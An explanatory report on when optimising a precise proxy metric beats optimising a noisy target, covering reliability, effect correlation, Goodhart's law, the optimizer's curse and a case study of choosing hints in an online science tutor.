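# Optimising a Low-Noise Proxy in Place of a Noisy Target: Variance, Correlation and Goodhart's Law

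## Why anyone optimises a stand-in for the real goal

A proxy is a measure that people optimise in place of the target, the outcome they want to improve. Companies judge a redesign by a week of clicks when they care about customers who stay for years, and doctors judge a drug by a blood count when they care about survival. Often this is a compromise. But choosing by the proxy can also improve the target more than choosing by the target itself, because measurements of the target may be so noisy that choosing by them is close to choosing at random.

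An online tutor might have five hints for one question about fractions. When a student answers wrongly, it shows one hint and asks for a second attempt. The designers want to keep the best hint. They can judge the hints by the student's next answer, which arrives within a minute, or by an exam that the students sit six months later. Designers of real tutors face the same choice. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a system that learns from past students which hint to show after a mistake.

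### Five hints and one exam

The exam is the right target because a tutor is meant to improve what students can do once the hint is gone, not just their answers thirty seconds after reading it. But the exam is close to useless for choosing among five hints. It comes half a year late, after many more students have seen whichever hint the program showed. Teachers, other homework and a bad night's sleep all affect the score. And the hint was a sentence or two on one question among hundreds, so even an excellent one moves the score very little.

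Suppose, for example, that students' exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Each hint has a true effect, which is the average change in score it would cause if measured without error. Let these true effects vary between hints with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which is generous for a single hint. The program shows each hint to 1,000 randomly chosen students and compares their average score with a baseline it already knows precisely. That average has an error with a standard deviation of 15/√1,000, or about 0.47 points. This error is sampling noise, which comes from observing finitely many people and shrinks as the sample grows. Here it is nearly five times as large as the differences the designers are trying to detect.

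Reliability puts the same fact on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the share of the observed variance in estimated effects that is variance of true effects, the definition that Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, takes over from the statistics of measurement error. For the exam it comes to

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.47²) ≈ 0.04.

So about 96% of the variation in the hints' exam results is luck.

Now suppose the designers judge each hint by whether students get the next answer right. If half of them do, the standard deviation between students is 0.5. Suppose also that the hints' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, since a hint can easily affect the answer it is about. With the same 1,000 students per hint, the sampling noise is 1.6 percentage points and the reliability is about 0.91. To judge the hints by the exam with equal reliability, the designers would need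 about 225,000 students per hint, or more than a million for one question.

*Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) describes a 1995 experiment that fits this pattern. Anderson and colleagues randomly gave students different versions of the Cognitive Tutor, a mathematics program. Students who could request hints finished the lesson faster, but the researchers could not detect an effect on learning. Perhaps there was none, or perhaps noise hid a small benefit.

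Technology companies face this problem daily. They call the target the north star metric, and often call a proxy for it a surrogate. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, drew on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Platforms with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. The outcomes the companies care about, such as how many people still use the service in six months, take far longer to appear. Waiting would not always help. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) points out that companies can often measure the north star during a test, but a typical change moves it too little to stand out from the noise.

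The designers' comparison produces a policy, which is a rule or trained model that chooses actions. Here the policy is just to show hint three after a wrong answer to this question. It will apply to every later student, so it matters a good deal whether the hint that leads to the best next answers also leads to the best exam results.

### Two correlations that can disagree

To judge the proxy, the designers need the effect correlation, written ρ, which is the correlation, across options or experiments, between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the target. Students who answer the next question correctly surely do better on the exam too, but that is a person-level correlation, between proxy and target values across individuals. Able students could score well on both measures even if the hints that most improve the next answer did nothing for the exam.

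The two correlations can have opposite signs. Imagine a news site that tries three headline styles on equal-sized groups of light, regular and heavy readers. Each cell below shows clicks per week and the share of readers who still use the site after six months.

| | Plain headlines | Teasing headlines | Clickbait headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light readers | 2 clicks, 60% stay | 3 clicks, 57% stay | 4 clicks, 54% stay |
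| Regular readers | 6 clicks, 75% stay | 7 clicks, 72% stay | 8 clicks, 69% stay |
| Heavy readers | 10 clicks, 90% stay | 11 clicks, 87% stay | 12 clicks, 84% stay |
| All readers | 6 clicks, 75% stay | 7 clicks, 72% stay | 8 clicks, 69% stay |

Within any column, people who click more are more likely to stay, with each extra weekly click associated with 3.75 percentage points more retention. Along any row, switching from plain headlines to clickbait adds two clicks but lowers retention by 6 points. An analyst with data on plain headlines alone might expect the same switch to raise retention by 7.5 points. The effect correlation is −1, although the person-level correlation is positive.

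Heavy readers click a lot and stay a long time because they like news or have free time, and a headline changes neither of these. Sigerson and colleagues give free time as an example of a trait that produces a correlation like this between two metrics without any causal link. They also cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora that varied how many adverts listeners heard. Estimates of the long-term effects from a range of observational methods were often wrong, sometimes even in sign. Clickbait is a common worry in the field. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, use it to motivate a simulation in which users who click more also buy more, but the tested changes move clicks and purchases in opposite directions.

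Medicine has the best-documented example. Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and if the tissue then removed contains no remaining invasive tumour, doctors call this a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients who had this response suffered relapses and other such events at 0.44 times the rate of those who did not. Across trials, however, a treatment's effect on the response rate accounted for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on event-free survival (R² = 0.03), which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.17 between the two effects. Twelve trials is not many, and the confidence interval for R² runs up to 0.25, but even at that value the response rate would be a weak guide to which drug to prefer.

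Buyse and colleagues offer three explanations, all of which also apply to hints and headlines. The first is confounding, which occurs in the table because patients with milder disease do well on both measures whatever the treatment. The second is that a treatment can affect survival through a route that bypasses the proxy, such as lethal side effects. The third is that people react to the proxy. If doctors later give more aggressive treatment to patients without a complete response, the weaker drug's patients may catch up, so that survival is the same for both drugs even though one did clearly better on the proxy.

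Not every proxy fails this way. In eight trials of drug treatment after surgery for early HER2-positive breast cancer, whose cells carry too much of a growth-promoting protein, the same group found that effects on disease-free survival closely tracked effects on overall survival (R² = 0.85). Outright reversals also seem uncommon online. Most participants in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues thought that short-run and long-run effects usually share a sign, and that published work overstates the exceptions because they are more interesting. They conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce. The exceptions cluster in a few areas, including content quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a random group of Facebook users for whom the company switched off several quality filters, of which the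 clickbait and advert-farm filters mattered most. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

So a person-level correlation does not determine the effect correlation. Provenzano treats the link between the two as an empirical question about a particular set of experiments and measures, which seems right. The effect correlation can also change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease worsened predicted treatment effects on survival almost perfectly in ten early trials (R² = 0.98). In a later set of 22 trials, R² was only 0.46, though nobody had gamed the measure. Buyse and colleagues connect the drop with the arrival of more effective drugs for patients whose first treatment had failed.

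### What optimisation does to a correlation

Optimisation can also change the correlation between the proxy and the target. Optimisation pressure is how hard a search pushes the proxy. One can measure it by the number of options compared or by the distance from the starting behaviour. Comparing fifty thousand machine-written hints applies far more pressure than comparing five hints. Distance matters because a program that trains itself to write hints may drift far from anything a teacher would write.

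The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone leans on it for purposes of control. Goodhart's law has since come to mean something broader, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the target once people optimise the measure. Campbell's law, a close relative from social science, says that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it. Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms that pass under Goodhart's name, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, worked them out further. In the tutoring example they look like this:

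- In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest proxy value also selects for error, so the winning hint owes part of its lead to a lucky draw of students and to whatever else lifts next answers without lifting exam scores.
- Extremal Goodhart sets in when the search leaves the range where the relation held: among ordinary hints, more help now may well mean more learning later, but the most helpful hint of all prints the answer.
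- Causal Goodhart comes from acting on something that does not cause the target, as when the tutor strikes out a wrong option before the second attempt, which makes a correct answer likelier and teaches nothing about fractions.
- Adversarial Goodhart needs another party with other aims, for instance hint writers who earn a bonus for correct second attempts and slip the solution into the wording.

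In practice these overlap, but they differ in how much harm they do. Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable because no proxy is exact, but on its own it is fairly mild. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Options with a high proxy value then still have a higher goal value on average than the rest, so the designers should pick the top hint but expect it to be less good than the proxy suggests. Testing more students would reduce the part of the error that is sampling noise. It would not help with a hint that prints the answer, because it would only measure the wrong thing more precisely.

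Sigerson and colleagues quote an anonymous workshop participant who gave an example of the causal kind. A company might find in its past experiments that changes which raise engagement at 7 days also raise it at 60 days. It could then send every user a notification every seventh day. This would raise 7-day engagement, but the reason it used to predict 60-day engagement would no longer hold.

A company can only tell that a proxy has gone wrong by checking it against the target, the slow, noisy measurement that the proxy was meant to replace. Provenzano calls this difficulty circular. The data that companies do have can also mislead them, because they usually estimate effects on the proxy and the target from the same people. If one group happens to contain more enthusiasts, both estimates rise together. This shared sampling noise can make the proxy and target appear to agree across experiments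 where nothing had any effect. The workshop's answer was to run at least some long experiments, and that seems hard to avoid.

Optimising a proxy therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the proxy's lower noise makes up for its imperfect correlation with the target. For a given set of options, this has an exact answer based on proxy quality, which *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) defines as the correlation between the estimated effect on the proxy and the true effect on the target. The second is whether that correlation holds once someone optimises the proxy. We cannot tell from past data alone, because the search may turn up options unlike any in the record.

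## How noise and correlation decide which measure to use

A precise proxy can be a better guide than the noisy target, depending on how closely true effects on the two are correlated, how noisy each measure is and how many people the designers can test. A simple statistical model combines these factors into one number for each measure, and the measure with the higher number leads to better choices.

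### Scoring a measure

Each option, such as a hint, has a true effect P on the proxy and a true effect Y on the target. Across the options the designers might try, these effects have standard deviations σ_P and σ_Y and correlation ρ. In the model, P and Y are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and the average Y among options with a given P is a linear function of P. Both effects are measured relative to the average option, so their means are zero.

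An experiment gives only estimates of P and Y, each equal to the true effect plus sampling noise. The noise averages zero, is unrelated to the true effects, and has a variance proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of people who see each option.

The designers see an estimated effect and care about the true effect on the target, so a natural score for any measure is the correlation between the two. For the proxy, this is the proxy quality that Tripuraneni and colleagues defined. To calculate it, start with the covariance between the estimated proxy effect and Y. The noise is unrelated to Y and so adds nothing, which leaves the covariance of the true effects, ρσ_Pσ_Y. But the noise does spread the estimates out, and their variance becomes σ_P² plus the noise variance. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the formula in Tripuraneni and colleagues:

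proxy quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / σ_P²).

The quality of judging by the proxy equals ρ times the square root of the proxy's reliability. The target's correlation with itself is 1, so the quality of judging by the target is the square root of the target's reliability.

In the tutoring example, with 1,000 students per hint, the exam has a reliability of about 0.04 and therefore a quality of 0.21. The next answer has a reliability of 0.91 and therefore a quality of 0.95ρ. The next answer is the better guide to exam results as long as ρ exceeds about 0.22, a fairly low correlation.

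### What quality is worth

Suppose the designers test k options and keep the one with the highest estimate. Under joint normality, an option whose estimate lies z standard deviations above average has an expected true effect on the target of quality × σ_Y × z. For the winner, the average z is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a guide to computing this number, gives 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. So

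expected gain = quality × σ_Y × expected maximum of k standard normals.

The true effects of the five hints on exam scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Designers who knew these effects perfectly would gain 0.116 points on average by keeping the best hint. Designers who judge by the exam gain 0.024 points. If ρ is only 0.5, judging by the next answer still gains 0.055 points, more than twice as much as judging by the exam. These gains are small, but each comes from a single hint.

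Quality also matters when there is only one new option to accept or reject. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) analysed a company that launches a change whenever its estimated effect on a proxy metric is positive. They found that the average return is proportional to the covariance of the true effects divided by the standard deviation of the estimated proxy effect. That ratio is again quality times σ_Y, so the ranking of measures stays the same.

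Quality also determines how often the sign is right. If effects centre on zero, the estimated effect and the true effect on the target have the same sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(quality) / π.

This follows from a formula in Tripuraneni and colleagues for the chance that both are positive. A measure with a quality of 0 gives the right sign half the time, and one with a quality of 1 always does. For the hints, the exam gives the right sign 57% of the time, and the next answer, with ρ at 0.5, does so 66% of the time.

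Plant and animal breeders have long used the same calculation for indirect selection, in which they improve one trait by choosing parents on another that is easier to measure. Heritability, the share of the observed variation that is genetic, takes the place of reliability. *Waterlogging Tolerance at Germination in Field Pea* gives the gain from indirect selection, relative to direct selection, as the genetic correlation times the square root of the ratio of the two heritabilities, which is the ratio of the two qualities. *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain*, a study of a perennial grain, uses Falconer and Mackay's version, which also includes how strictly the breeder selects on each trait. The study then divides by the length of a breeding cycle, because a quick measure allows more rounds of selection in the same time. Tutors that can compare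 new hints every week instead of every school year would have the same advantage.

Indirect selection can improve a trait more than direct selection, at least in breeders' predictions. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* predicts that selecting directly on one tail-damage trait would improve it by 0.535 genetic standard deviations, while selecting on a different, correlated trait would improve it by 0.610. Part of the difference comes from how strictly breeders could select on each trait, so it is not due to accuracy alone.

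### Where the target overtakes the proxy

More data helps the target more than the proxy, because the target has more noise to lose. At some sample size the target therefore becomes the better guide. To find it, write the ratio of noise variance to true-effect variance as a/n for the target and b/n for the proxy. The two qualities are then

target: 1 / √(1 + a/n)

proxy: ρ / √(1 + b/n).

The proxy wins when its quality is higher. For positive ρ, squaring both sides and clearing the fractions turns this condition into

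ρ²(n + a) > n + b.

Collecting the terms in n gives the crossover. The proxy is better when

n < (ρ²a − b) / (1 − ρ²).

The simulation settings in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* provide plausible numbers. They represent a target that barely moves when the product changes and a proxy that responds more easily. True effects have a variance of 1 on the proxy and 0.01 on the target, with ρ = 0.8. The variance between individual people is 25 on the proxy and 16 on the target. Each experiment compares a treatment group of n people with an equally large control group, which doubles the noise variance. So b is 2 × 25 / 1 = 50 and a is 2 × 16 / 0.01 = 3,200.

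The crossover is then (0.64 × 3,200 − 50) / 0.36 = 5,550 people per group. That figure and the table below were calculated for this report from the paper's settings and do not appear in the paper. The gains are in standard deviations of the true effects on the target, for a company that tests ten changes and keeps the best.

| People per group | Quality, proxy | Quality, target | Sign right, proxy | Sign right, target | Gain, proxy | Gain, target |
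|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 73% | 56% | 1.01 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 79% | 66% | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| 5,550 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 79% | 79% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 20,000 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 79% | 88% | 1.23 | 1.43 |

A company gives up more than a third of the gain it could have had if it uses the target metric with 1,000 people per group, and about a seventh if it uses the proxy with 20,000 per group.

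The crossover is very sensitive to ρ. With the same noise, it falls to 1,000 people per group if ρ is 0.5 and rises to about 13,400 if ρ is 0.9. This is a problem because ρ is usually what the company knows least about.

Companies often launch a change only if its estimated effect is statistically significant, and this also moves the crossover. The requirement multiplies the expected return by a constant, as Chou and colleagues remark, but the formula in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* shows that the constant is smaller for noisier measures, so it affects the comparison between two of them. With that paper's threshold (a one-sided test at the 5% level), the crossover for average returns moves from 5,550 to roughly 23,000 people per group. This is largely because a noisy metric needs a large estimated effect to reach significance, so a company that judges by the target rejects most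 of its good changes. It would earn more by launching every change with a positive estimate, if launching costs nothing.

A precise proxy also lets a company test more ideas. Suppose it has 20,000 people for treatment groups and as many for control groups. If it judges changes by the target, it does best by testing about ten changes on 2,000 people each, for an expected gain of 0.95 standard deviations. With a hundred changes tested on 200 people each, the gain drops to 0.61 because the estimates become too noisy. If it judges by the proxy, the hundred small experiments give a gain of 1.79, compared with 1.22 for the ten large ones. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* similarly concludes that, across a whole programme of experiments, a company with a better proxy should run more tests with fewer people in each.

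### What more data cannot fix

As n grows, the quality of the proxy approaches ρ. In the table, increasing the number of people twentyfold raises it only from 0.78 to 0.80. Even an infinitely large experiment would get the sign of the target's change right just under 80% of the time, because some changes truly help the proxy but harm the target, or the reverse.

When ρ is close to zero, the proxy is of little use, however precise it is. In the breast cancer trials, treatment effects on the response rate had a correlation of roughly 0.17 with effects on event-free survival. If the model held for those trials, a treatment's effect on the response rate would have the same sign as its effect on survival at most 55% of the time, however many patients were enrolled. In the example with a = 3,200 and b = 50, a proxy with ρ below 0.125 is worse than the target at every sample size, because ρ²a is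 then smaller than b and the crossover is negative.

When a proxy decides what to launch, a larger experiment can raise the risk of launching a change that has no effect on the target. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* simulated such changes and counted how often each metric would lead to a launch. Judging by the target kept the risk at 5%. Judging by the proxy gave a higher risk, which grew with the sample size unless ρ was 1. This happens because a change with no effect on the target can still affect the proxy, and a larger experiment is more likely to detect that effect. With ρ = 0.8 and the settings above, the risk works out at about 28% with 1,000 people per group and 45% with 20,000.

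The ceiling also means that no proxy is best for every experiment. For example, a second proxy might track the target more closely than the one above (ρ = 0.9) but have sixteen times the noise ratio (b = 800). The first proxy has the higher quality below about 2,800 people per group, and the second has the higher quality above that. For this reason, the weights in Google's composite proxies, which combine several metrics, change with the size of the experiment.

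### The winner disappoints, but is still the best choice

Whichever measure the designers use, the winning option will tend to look better than it is. This is the winner's curse, a version of which occurs at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the same thing happens to anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

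*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the option the designers chose with the truly best option. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, or they would not have chosen it, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error must average zero or more.

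In Smith and Winkler's simulations, if three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average. With ten options, the figure is 1.54. The overstatement is largest when the options are equally good, because the choice is then pure luck. If the true values of three options are −1, 0 and 1, the average overstatement falls to 0.22, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

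In the normal model, an option's expected true effect is its estimated effect times the reliability. When the designers judge five hints by the exam, the winner will appear to add about 0.56 points on average, more than twenty times its expected true effect of 0.024 points. When they judge by the next answer, the correction is much smaller, reducing an apparent gain of 6.1 percentage points to 5.5.

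*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that shares its title with Smith and Winkler's paper, stresses that the naive estimate of the chosen hint's benefit is at fault, not the choice of hint. If the estimates for all options are equally reliable, shrinking them by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. The order can change when some options have been tested more than others. A hint that looks excellent after 50 students should often rank below one that looks good after 5,000. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of shrinkage towards a prior expectation, although, as Ben-Haim points out, someone has to supply the prior.

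Another remedy is to choose an option with one group of people and measure its benefit with another. Chou and colleagues do this by dividing the people in each experiment into several parts. They pick a winner using all parts but one, measure it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. This removes the curse but introduces a small pessimistic bias, because each choice uses slightly less data than the company has. The only other remedy is to include more people in each experiment, since running more experiments does not remove the curse, and even large companies have a limited number of users.

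In the same model, the expected gain on the target never falls as the designers add options, as long as ρ is positive, because the expected target effect rises linearly with the proxy estimate. But the gain rises more and more slowly, since the expected maximum of k standard normals is 1.54 for ten options, 2.51 for a hundred, 2.75 for two hundred and only 6.45 for ten billion. The gap also widens between how good the winner looks and how good it is, though both keep rising.

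The model therefore includes only regressional Goodhart. A designer who believed it completely would see no more risk in comparing fifty thousand machine-written hints than in comparing five. If ρ is negative, as in the clickbait example, harder selection lowers the expected target from the start.

### Why past experiments give the wrong correlation

All of these calculations need ρ, which companies try to learn from past experiments. The obvious method is to plot the estimated effects on the proxy against the estimated effects on the target, one point per experiment, and compute the correlation. This gives the wrong answer because of shared sampling noise. When the same people supply both estimates,

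covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling noise.

Provenzano traces this equation to statistical models that combine medical trials, and credits Cunningham and Kim with deriving it for online experiments. The noise term is the sum of two contributions, one from each group, and each is the person-level covariance between the two metrics divided by the number of people in that group.

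Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation that an analyst would see on average with many experiments. Let r_P and r_Y be the reliabilities of the proxy and the target, and c the correlation between their sampling noise. The raw correlation is then

ρ√(r_P r_Y) + c√((1 − r_P)(1 − r_Y)).

So noise shrinks the true correlation's contribution to the raw correlation and adds part of the person-level correlation. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with 1,500 artificial experiments in which ρ is 0.2, the noise correlation is 0.7, and noise makes up two thirds of the variance of each estimate. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a raw correlation of 0.53. They call the example exaggerated, but many proxies in their own data had noise correlations of about 0.6 with the target.

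The raw correlation can also understate ρ. In the settings from *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, the noise correlation is 0.4 and ρ is 0.8, but with 1,000 people per group the raw correlation is only 0.46. An analyst who used 0.46 as ρ would put the crossover near 790 people per group instead of 5,550, and would switch to the target far too early.

Bibaut and colleagues point out that noise without a shared component only pulls the estimated relationship towards zero, while shared noise can push it in either direction and even give it the wrong sign. To demonstrate the problem, they used 96 comparisons from Netflix and fitted a line through the estimated effects on a short-term and a long-term metric that are highly correlated across people. When they cut each experiment down to one million people, the line was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. The true effects were the same,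 so the difference came from noise. Even a million people are too few to avoid this, because effects on long-term metrics are often minute.

More experiments would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong number, because each one adds the same kind of shared noise. Chou and colleagues found the same error when a company scores a proxy by the apparent target gains from the changes that the proxy would have led it to launch. In their simulation of smaller experiments, a proxy with almost no true relation to the target scored higher than a good one, because the poor proxy's noise was more strongly correlated with the target's noise.

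One standard correction is to estimate the noise covariance from individual-level data, which is easy with millions of users, and subtract it. The other is to split the people in each experiment at random, then estimate the proxy effect on one half and the target effect on the other. The two estimates come from different people, so their errors are independent and the noise covariance is zero on average. Both corrections recover the covariance of the true effects. To get ρ, the analyst must also remove the noise from the two variances, which is hard for a target with reliability as low as the exam's.

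### What the model assumes

Tripuraneni and colleagues note that the quality formula uses only variances and covariances, so it does not require normal distributions, though it does require unbiased estimates. Normality does matter for the gain from picking the best of k and for the chance of getting the sign right. Real effects often have heavier tails than a normal distribution, with a few changes that matter far more than the rest. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* repeated its simulations with such effects and found the same broad pattern. However, heavy tails can do more damage under the much stronger selection used to train language models against a reward model.

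Linearity matters more, because the guarantee that harder selection never hurts depends entirely on it. Past experiments can support a straight line only over the range they cover. The five hints all lie within that range, but a hint that prints the answer lies far outside it, and the model would rank that hint highest.

The model also assumes that the next option comes from the same distribution as the past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption, although they found no significant evidence against it in their experiments. Chou and colleagues add that the benefit of one launch must not depend on which others the company has made, as it would if two features were redundant.

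Even a moderate shift in the population can change which measure is better. If ρ fell from 0.8 to 0.6 in the worked example, the crossover would drop from 5,550 to about 1,700 people per group. A company running experiments with 3,000 people per group would then do better using the target, even though its proxy would be as precise as before.

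## Choosing hints for a million students

The CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit that offers free online courses, must choose between a noisy target and a precise proxy for each of thousands of questions. Schmucker and colleagues used data from its tutor in six middle and high school science courses to find the best help for each question.

### Nine months of random hints

A practice session covers one topic and ends when the student has given ten correct answers or the questions run out. After a wrong first answer, the tutor shows one piece of help and the student tries the same question again. Subject experts wrote several pieces of help for most questions, including short hints, paragraphs from the lesson and definitions of key words. For some question types, the tutor can also remove a wrong option or reveal the answer's first letter. Sometimes it gives no help, which provides a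 baseline.

From August 2022 to May 2023, the tutor chose at random among the help available for each question. Strong and weak students were equally likely to see any given hint, so the average result after a hint is an unbiased estimate of its effect. Data from students who request help would be harder to interpret, because they differ from other students.

The tutor chose help in this way more than 23.8 million times, for about a million students. Schmucker and colleagues kept only the questions with at least 100 observations for every piece of help, which left 43,355 pieces of help on 10,210 questions. The courses contain over 36,000 questions, but mistakes are concentrated in a small share of them. In biology, for example, about 15% of the questions accounted for 80% of the wrong answers.

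The researchers also left out sessions in which the student answered fewer than five different questions. This slightly weakens the guarantee that the estimates are unbiased. If a confusing hint makes some students quit early, their sessions are excluded and the hint looks better than it is.

The researchers used the remaining data to train policies that pick one piece of help per question and show it to every student who gets the question wrong. Choosing help for each student hardly improved on this. They found a significant benefit from personal choice for three of the roughly 7,500 pieces of help on second attempts, and for one on estimated ability.

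### What the tutor could measure

The designers wanted students to gain knowledge and stay engaged, but a website can observe neither directly. Schmucker and colleagues therefore defined seven outcomes that they could compute from the logs. They concentrated on three:

- Second-attempt correctness is 1 if the student answers the same question correctly after the help, and 0 otherwise. This corresponds to the "next answer" in the example of the five hints.
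- Session success is 1 if the student reaches ten correct answers in the session, and 0 otherwise.
- Ability is an estimate of how well the student knows the topic, calculated from first answers to all the questions in the session.

The other four are correctness on the next question, the share of later questions the student gets right first time, the response time on those questions, and the student's own confidence rating at the end.

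The ability estimate comes from item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised tests. In the three-parameter version that the tutor uses, a student with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones, and c is the chance of a lucky guess. Allowing for difficulty matters because the tutor gives harder questions to stronger students. Second attempts do not enter the estimate, so a hint can raise it only through the student's first answers to later questions.

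Ability is closer to what the designers wanted than second-attempt correctness, so ability can be treated as the target and second-attempt correctness as the proxy. Ability is also far noisier. On the average biology question, the best and worst pieces of help differed by 23 percentage points in second-attempt correctness, about half a standard deviation between students. In ability they differed by 0.30 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Telling the best from the worst with equal confidence would take nearly ten times as many students with ability as with second-attempt correctness, and about eleven times as many with session success.

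Even those figures make the noisy measures look better than they are, because noise itself creates gaps. Each piece of help in biology had about 424 observations on average, so six equally good pieces would still appear to differ by about 0.23 points in ability from best to worst. Most of the observed gap of 0.30 could therefore be noise. For second attempts, noise alone would produce a gap of about 6 percentage points, well below the observed 23. If the published gaps come from raw averages, as they seem to, they imply a reliability of about 0.94 for second attempts and at most about 0.4 for ability.

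The researchers found a similar pattern in their own significance tests, which used analysis of variance to check whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain. Across the six courses, the tests detected differences between the available pieces of help on 70.5% of questions for second attempts, 11.0% for ability and 10.9% for session success. Chance alone would produce 5%.

### Why the proxy won on the average question

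Schmucker and colleagues found that, for the average question, choosing help by second attempts was the best way to raise all three outcomes, including ability and session success. Choosing the help with the highest average ability in past data often failed, even when the goal was to raise ability. When they ranked the help for a question on one part of the data and checked the ranking on another, the order frequently changed. They report this comparison from preliminary experiments and do not tabulate it for all questions.

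Their correlations provide a rough check. Within the average biology question, second-attempt correctness correlates at 0.27 with ability, but only 0.04 with correctness on the next question. Ability correlates at 0.64 with the share of later questions answered correctly first time and 0.35 with session success. The paper does not specify whether these correlations are across students or across pieces of help. If 0.27 is across students, it is weak evidence about ρ, for the same reason that heavy readers' clicks are weak evidence about headlines.

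Suppose instead that 0.27 is the correlation between the estimated effects of different pieces of help, and that shared sampling noise is negligible. Noise in the estimates has then pulled it below ρ. The quality of the proxy is 0.27 divided by the square root of ability's reliability, and the quality of judging by ability is that square root. Second attempts are therefore the better guide whenever the reliability of ability is below 0.27. The figure of 0.4 is higher, but it assumes equal numbers of students for every piece of help, and unequal numbers would lower it. A reliability of 0.2 would fit the finding and would put ρ at about 0.6. So the finding is plausible, though the proxy's advantage may be small.

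### A test for each question

Second attempts were not the better guide on every question. Where the tutor had more data, or the pieces of help differed more, direct training on a broader goal sometimes worked better. Schmucker and colleagues defined that goal as a combined reward:

reward = 0.4 × second-attempt correctness + 0.6 × ability.

They chose the weights with subject experts, after comparing eleven policies that ranged from ability alone to second attempts alone. They wanted to keep students engaged by getting them past the current question, while teaching them something they could use on other questions. But ability varies so much more between students than second-attempt results do that the combined reward is almost as noisy as ability itself.

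To decide which measure to use, the researchers ran the same procedure on each question:

1. Find the help with the highest average combined reward and the help with the highest second-attempt correctness.
2. Use a one-sided Welch t-test to check whether the first has a significantly higher combined reward than the second.
3. If it does, show the help with the higher reward. Otherwise, show the help with the best second attempts.

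Welch's test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, without assuming that both groups vary equally:

t = (average A − average B) / √(variance A / n_A + variance B / n_B).

Take an invented multiple-choice question that asks which part of a plant cell captures light. The tutor has shown each of two pieces of help to 400 students. After it removes a wrong option, 70% get the second attempt right and their average ability is 0.05. After a hint that the name comes from the Greek word for green, 58% get it right and their average ability is 0.20. The combined rewards are

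removed option: 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.310

Greek hint: 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.352.

The hint has the higher reward, and removing an option has the better second attempts. The reward has a standard deviation of about 1.2 in the tutor's real data, so

t = 0.042 / √(1.44/400 + 1.44/400) ≈ 0.49.

If the two were equally good, a lead at least this large would arise by chance 31% of the time, which is not significant, so the tutor removes an option. The tutor would need about 4,400 students for each piece of help for the same lead to be significant at the 5% level. If average ability after the hint were 0.40 instead of 0.20, the lead would be 0.162 and t about 1.9. A lead at least that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time, so the tutor would show the hint.

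Rejecting the hint in the first version is reasonable even though its observed reward is higher, because most of its advantage is in the less reliable measure. If ability has a reliability of 0.4, the hint's lead of 0.15 in ability shrinks to an expected 0.06, which adds 0.036 to the combined reward. The removed option's lead of 12 percentage points in second attempts shrinks only to about 11, which adds 0.045. So removing an option is expected to do slightly better even on the combined reward.

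The crossover formula's logic would allow a finer rule than this one, which ignores all the evidence on ability whenever the test fails. A weighted blend of both measures would use more of the data. The winner's curse also affects the test, so a nominal 5% threshold is too lenient. Schmucker and colleagues partly addressed this by trying thresholds from 1% to 10% and keeping the one that worked best on held-out data.

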